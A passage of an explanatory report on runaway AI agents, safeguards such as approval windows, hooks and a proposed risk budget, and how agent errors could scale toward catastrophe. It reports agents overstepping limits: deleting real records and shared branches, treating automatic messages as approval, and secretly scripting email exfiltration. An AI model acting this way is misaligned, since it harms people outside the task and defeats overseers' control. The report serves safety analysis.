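Human approval is a reliable limit only when people can see what they are approving. In early August, Anthropic fixed a fault that let invisible characters hide part of a command in the approval window. Later that month, Claude Code stopped offering "don't ask again" for actions too long to display in full. Agents can also misread a conversation and conclude that someone has approved an action. To prevent this, Claude Code has since July attached a note to its automatic messages about background tasks, stating that no person has written anything.

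Owners can write their own rules as hooks that run before each action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a script reads every database command and blocks those that would change data. The check works the same way however many commands the agent runs, but it can fail silently. On macOS and Linux, if the owner forgets to give the script permission to run, the hook fails and blocks nothing. In November, developers who build on Claude Code's software kit gained an option to block an action if the check itself breaks.

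Removing a tool can also give less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's documentation describes a code reviewer that has no file-editing tools but can still run shell commands, which can change files. To make the reviewer read-only, the owner has to restrict the shell too or give the agent an isolated copy of the files.

### A budget for risk

These limits all either count actions or require approval for each one. They don't measure how likely a whole tree of agents is to cause serious harm. Wang proposes a method for this, Progressive Risk Vesting. Agents can start any number of sub-agents in an isolated environment, within separate limits on computing. The owner sets a total allowed risk for the whole job, and the program subtracts from it only when an agent receives authority to do something irreversible.

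The owner first defines the harm to avoid, such as a leak of customer data, and the largest acceptable chance of it, *δ*, for example 1%. When an agent asks to carry out an irreversible action, a gate that the agents can't change checks fixed rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. It then assigns the action a risk value, which must be at least as large as the chance that the action causes the harm. If that value is no larger than what remains of *δ*, the gate subtracts it and permits the action once. Otherwise it refuses or asks for a narrower request.

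With a budget of 1%, two actions that each use 0.4% leave 0.2%, so the gate refuses a third action of the same size. Rejected requests use none of the budget, nor do requests that the agent withdraws before receiving access. If an action fails after it has begun, retrying it uses more of the budget. The budget therefore also limits runaway loops. An agent that repeats a payment using 0.1% each time can make at most ten attempts, regardless of what the model writes.

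Wang proves that the chance of any such harm in the whole tree is at most *δ*. The argument rests on a simple fact, that the chance of at least one of several events is never greater than the sum of their individual chances. Let *aᵢ* be the charge for action *i*. The two conditions are

P(action *i* causes harm, given everything known before its approval) ≤ *aᵢ*

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + … ≤ *δ*

It follows that P(any harm) ≤ *δ*. This bound holds even when agents share a model, because the proof doesn't assume that they make mistakes independently. It also holds however deep the tree grows and in whatever order the agents ask. The agents can divide the budget among themselves, as long as none of them copies it. For example, an agent that holds 1% might keep 0.2% and give 0.4% to each of two sub-agents.

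An agent can explore more if its risk budget is used up by granting authority to act instead of by starting new agents. Wang tested this in a simulation in which an agent starts several helpers, receives an imperfect score for each helper's proposal and carries out the one with the highest score. The risk budget was 5%. When every new helper used 1%, the agent could start at most five. When only the chosen proposal used 1%, the best number of helpers was 14, and the average result improved by 5.75% after a deduction for the extra helpers. The size of that gain depends on the numbers Wang chose for the simulation, but the direction is general, because an agent can do everything under the second rule that it can do under the first, as long as both rules deduct the same amount.

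An accurate charge is the hardest condition to meet. Wang assumes that someone can supply it and doesn't show how to learn it. Even in simple conditions, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without any harm to be 95% confident that an action causes harm less than once in 1,000 times. Those trials must also resemble the cases in which agents will ask for authority, which are often the difficult ones. Old tests can become misleading if an attacker changes what the agents read or if the model is updated.

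A charge must also cover everything that an approval allows. If the gate gives an agent a key that works for an hour, the charge must cover every use of the key in that hour and the consequences of each use. A request approved by a person still needs a charge, because it goes through the gate again.

The isolation also has to be real. Under Wang's method, an owner who believed OpenAI's July test was isolated would have assigned no risk to the agents' work, and the guarantee would have been worthless. The guarantee fails too if agents can take control of the gate. The definition of harm can also be too narrow. For example, a rule that covers only deletion would miss the privacy risk from an agent that reads files.

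The risk budget doesn't limit cost, since agents without authority can multiply forever without using any of it. Wang says separate limits on computing and on the number of agents running at once are therefore still needed. The budget also covers only one job at a time, so a company that runs 1,000 jobs, each with a budget of 1%, could still average up to ten harmful jobs.

Wang hasn't tested the method on working agents, but proposes trials in disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks. The trials would compare it with unrestricted spawning and with a charge for every new agent, measuring how often agents cause harm and how much useful work they finish.

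## Could a runaway agent cause a catastrophe?

The runaway loops described so far cost their owners money or left programs running on a server, and none hurt large numbers of people. A catastrophe would seriously harm many people outside the owner's organization in a way nobody could quickly reverse, such as by permanently destroying a hospital network's records. An agent might conceivably cause one without seeking power, by repeating a mistake in a critical system.

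Most research on AI catastrophes is about loss of control, which is a different danger from runaway loops. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Its severe scenarios require a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability harmfully, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity. According to the review, systems in early 2026 did not have the necessary capabilities. The review treats agents' mistakes separately, as a reliability problem, and warns that these mistakes can do harm before anyone can intervene.

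A runaway agent could cause a catastrophe without deceiving or evading anyone, but only if it had access to something important and people failed to stop it in time. According to the Hindustan Times, a United Nations scientific panel used a broader definition of loss of control in September 2026, in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A runaway agent that nobody could stop would fit that definition whatever its aim.

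### What very large harm would require

For a runaway agent to cause a catastrophe, four conditions would probably have to hold at once. The agent must have authority over something many people depend on, such as payments, share trading or a power supply. Its actions must add up or be impossible to undo. The error must occur on a large scale, usually because many agents share it, although one very fast program can have the same effect. And the agents must keep acting for longer than the affected system can withstand.

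The time a system can absorb depends on its reserves:

time before serious harm = reserve ÷ (wrong actions per minute × loss per action)

For example, if a hundred agents each issue six wrong $50 refunds a minute, the company loses $30,000 a minute, and a $1 million reserve lasts about 33 minutes. If the payment provider accepts only 60 refunds a minute, the reserve lasts about five and a half hours. Checking once an hour is then enough to catch the problem before the money runs out, but it may not be without the quota.

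The best-documented cases meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Case | Authority over | Lasting harm | Scale of the error | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent, 2026 | Its owner's cloud account | A bill that grew with each retry | One agent | About a day |
| PocketOS agent, 2026 | A company's live data | Deleted database and latest backups | One agent, one call | Nine seconds |
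| Knight Capital, 2012 | Live share orders | Losses that grew with each trade | One faulty program, 4 million trades | 45 minutes |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | Another company's systems, through stolen logins | Copied private code | About 700 agents | Two to three days |

No known case combines a looping language-model agent with all four conditions. Only the Hugging Face attack combined many language-model agents with live systems and a slow response, and its agents were pursuing a goal, not stuck in a loop. The harm was also limited, because the agents copied code and did not destroy a service people depended on. Knight's software was a runaway, but it contained no language model.

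### Why most runaways stay small

Runaway agents tend to limit themselves, partly because they use up resources. A loop that only calls a model ends when the owner's credit runs out, unless the account buys more automatically. Outside services also have quotas, which protect other people even when the owner has set no limit. This is consistent with the bills that someone can vouch for, which range from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

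Repetition also attracts attention, and DN42's members noticed the agent there while it was still running. But loops that bother nobody can last much longer, like the conversation between Ash and Flux or the Codex agent that ran while its owner was in Europe. People may notice harmful loops sooner because the victims complain, though there are too few public cases to show how much sooner. Noticing a problem also does not necessarily stop it, as the OpenAI timeline showed.

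Most agents also have little opportunity to do lasting damage. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how its customers use agents, which found that most actions were low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Darwin's company blog post about the study, *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, reports that about 80% of actions came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

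These figures support the self-limiting argument for typical agents, but a catastrophe would come from an atypical one. If agents take ten million actions a day, 0.8% is still 80,000 irreversible actions. The study also doesn't measure how much harm each action could do, because it counts sending an email and deleting an archive the same.

A further argument is that an agent too confused to stop is usually too confused to do anything difficult. The closest research is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

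error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, from 0 to 1. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question scores 0. With squared errors, a model that picks the right answer 70% of the time and each of three wrong ones 10% of the time scores 0.8.

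Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent they were, even among attempts at the same task. Incoherent here means that more of their error came from variance. On coding tasks, attempts with more actions than the median were more incoherent than shorter ones, although both scored about equally well. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and, less clearly, more incoherent on the hardest ones.

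From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Such accidents could still be catastrophic, just as a chemical plant can explode without anyone intending it.

The result bears on the shared-error condition because if the same model makes different mistakes each time, a thousand copies are less likely to make the same one. But the experiments compared separate attempts, while a runaway can repeat one mistake thousands of times within a single attempt. The experiments also measured how consistent the errors were, not how much harm the errors would do.

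Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as theory predicts. They note that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. Their tasks had clear targets, and they warn that consistent errors could dominate when the training goal is wrong.

### Why the usual limits may fail

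The limits on agents are getting looser as agents take on longer jobs. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England speech, cites estimates that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. At the faster rate, the longest task grows eightfold in a year, and an owner who keeps the turn cap just above the longest useful job would have to raise it eightfold too. A runaway agent could take eight times as many turns. Because the model rereads its context on each turn, the run could cost up to 64 times as much if the context isn't summarized. Claude Code's changing limits on sub-agents reflect the same pressure, but they don't show that looser limits have caused more harm.

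An agent can also be competent and still run away if it is wrong about one thing. In one of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company in a test, but it reached a real business with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records, according to the Hindustan Times. An agent that worked through a list of targets with the same mistaken belief could repeat that damage.

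Anthropic's internal incident log includes a more ordinary example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Anthropic's engineers say they do not currently see agents pursuing goals of their own, and they tuned the model that checks actions in auto mode to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Their experience supports treating accidents as the more immediate problem, but it can't show that accidents will stay small when agents have more authority.

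It is less clear whether agents would make the same mistake at the same time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail in correlated ways, but that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. Breeden warns that trading agents could worsen market stress if they respond similarly to the same events.

A simulation by four economists at the European Central Bank gives partly opposite evidence. In the simulation, described in Mint's *Recall Black Monday?*, investors decided whether to withdraw money from a fund. Simple agents that learned by trial and error tended to act together, and sometimes all withdrew when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents based on language models formed different expectations about one another, so some withdrew and others did not. This fits Hägele and colleagues' finding of inconsistent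 errors, but agents can still make the same mistake. If a data feed gives a thousand agents the same wrong price, they may all act on it, even if they would disagree about a difficult question. The agents at OpenAI also came to share a mistaken belief about their test by telling each other about it.

A harmful action may require very little skill. On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed that figure into the field for the number of units, according to the FCA (2024), Britain's financial markets regulator. The resulting order was for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden.

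The FCA says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, but the other $189 billion went to a trading program. The program was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day, and it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of what it had received. Markets Media reports that some European share indices dropped for a few minutes at the same time. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million.

No AI agent or loop was involved, but a language model could fill in the wrong field as easily as a person could, and an agent could send the order again.

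### A selling loop in the stock market

In November 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit that significant loss-of-control events were already happening, citing the attack on Hugging Face. He said they had so far occurred in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets".

Russell's main worry, described in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, is a system capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match what people want, rather than a confused agent in a loop. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) reports that his scenarios include a coordinated trading attack that causes a global recession. This is an expert's warning about capable agents, and he did not claim that an accidental loop had already moved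 a market.

Markets are still useful for studying an accident because they have strict limits and well-documented failures. Suppose a fund with $10 billion of shares has 20 agents that must each sell $5 million of them. The orders go through, but a fault in the fund's software loses the confirmations, so each agent concludes that its order failed and resends it every minute.

| Step | What happens | Safeguard that would have to fail |
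|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agents send orders without asking anyone | A person's approval of each order |
| 2 | They repeat orders that have already gone through | A token that identifies repeats, or a check of the broker's records |
| 3 | Every repeat is of normal size and passes the size check | A hard limit on the total value of the day's orders |
| 4 | Warnings appear, but nobody responds | Monitoring that stops trading by itself |
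| 5 | The sales go through at full speed and push prices down | A program that spreads orders over time, and the exchange's own pauses |
| 6 | Agents at other firms start selling too | Differences between the firms' agents, or a market-wide stop |

The fund meant to sell $100 million in total. With a hard daily limit of $200 million, the agents would send the whole batch twice before the limit blocked the third, so the fund would sell $100 million too much. Citigroup had no such block in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*.

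Without the limit, and with no delay in selling, the agents would sell $4.5 billion in 45 minutes, as long as Knight's software ran, and would run out of shares after 100 minutes. But if a trading program spread each order evenly over eight hours, the fund would have sold only about $216 million after 45 minutes, less than 5% as much, and staff could cancel the rest. A speed limit like this slows the selling before anyone notices the mistake, but it only helps if someone eventually does.

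The six safeguards offer much less protection if a single cause can disable several of them. If each of the first five fails one time in ten, independently of the others, they all fail once in 100,000 faults. But if there is also a 1% chance that a single cause disables all five, such as one team setting them all up wrongly, the chance that they all fail is about 1%, a thousand times higher. Several of Knight's safeguards failed on the same morning, which shows why independence is a risky assumption.

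Even if the first five safeguards failed, the fund would probably lose a great deal of money and disrupt the market without causing a catastrophe. The market recovered quickly after Citigroup's $1.4 billion sale, and $4.5 billion is only about three times as much. The public would be seriously harmed only if the selling spread to many firms and caused losses so large that some of them could not recover.

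There is no public case of language-model agents at several firms accidentally selling together, and there are reasons to doubt it could happen today. Breeden says trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. Exchanges already pause trading after sharp price falls. The Bank of England is still exploring whether markets also need a way to limit or stop trading when faulty AI models cause a crash.

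Damage from a runaway agent could be harder to limit or undo in other systems than in a stock market, where exchanges close every day and record each trade, and officials can cancel some trades afterwards. A cloud provider might delete a customer's data and backups in one operation, and a power network has to balance supply and demand continuously. Public cases provide no direct evidence about runaway agents controlling a power network, so the market scenario is not enough to judge how dangerous they would be there.

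### Observations that would raise or lower concern

The clearest warning sign would be agents gaining wider authority without hard limits on totals. Breeden considers it unrealistic for a person to approve every action agents take in finance, so the controls that replace approval matter more than the number of agents. The Hindustan Times cites reports that several American banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. In June the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance that calls for people to be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model, including through a kill switch. Drills showing that staff can stop every agent within minutes, including agents that have started others, would lower concern much more than a written policy.

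The share of irreversible actions is also worth tracking. If it rose well above Anthropic's figure of 0.8% while human involvement fell, ordinary mistakes would be more likely to do lasting damage. Weighting actions by potential loss would be even better, since one agent that controls a bank's payments could do more harm than thousands that send emails.

Evidence of shared errors would raise concern more than another large bill would. For example, a model update or a common tool might cause agents at several unconnected companies to make the same wrong change on the same day. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and an innovation centre of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of which agent designs lead to herding. Concern would fall if agents that share a model still acted differently after receiving the same false information, which is a harder test than asking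 for their opinions about a fund.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, 2026, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to the Hindustan Times. The rise might mean that agents have become more dangerous, but it could also mean that there are more agents or more people reporting incidents. The count does not separate runaway loops from other incidents or measure how long agents kept going after their first wrong action.

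Reports of near misses would help if companies explained why no harm followed. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient after its context was reset. The agent never ran the scripts. A company has much more reason to expect no harm next time if a safeguard blocked the action than if the agent happened not to act.
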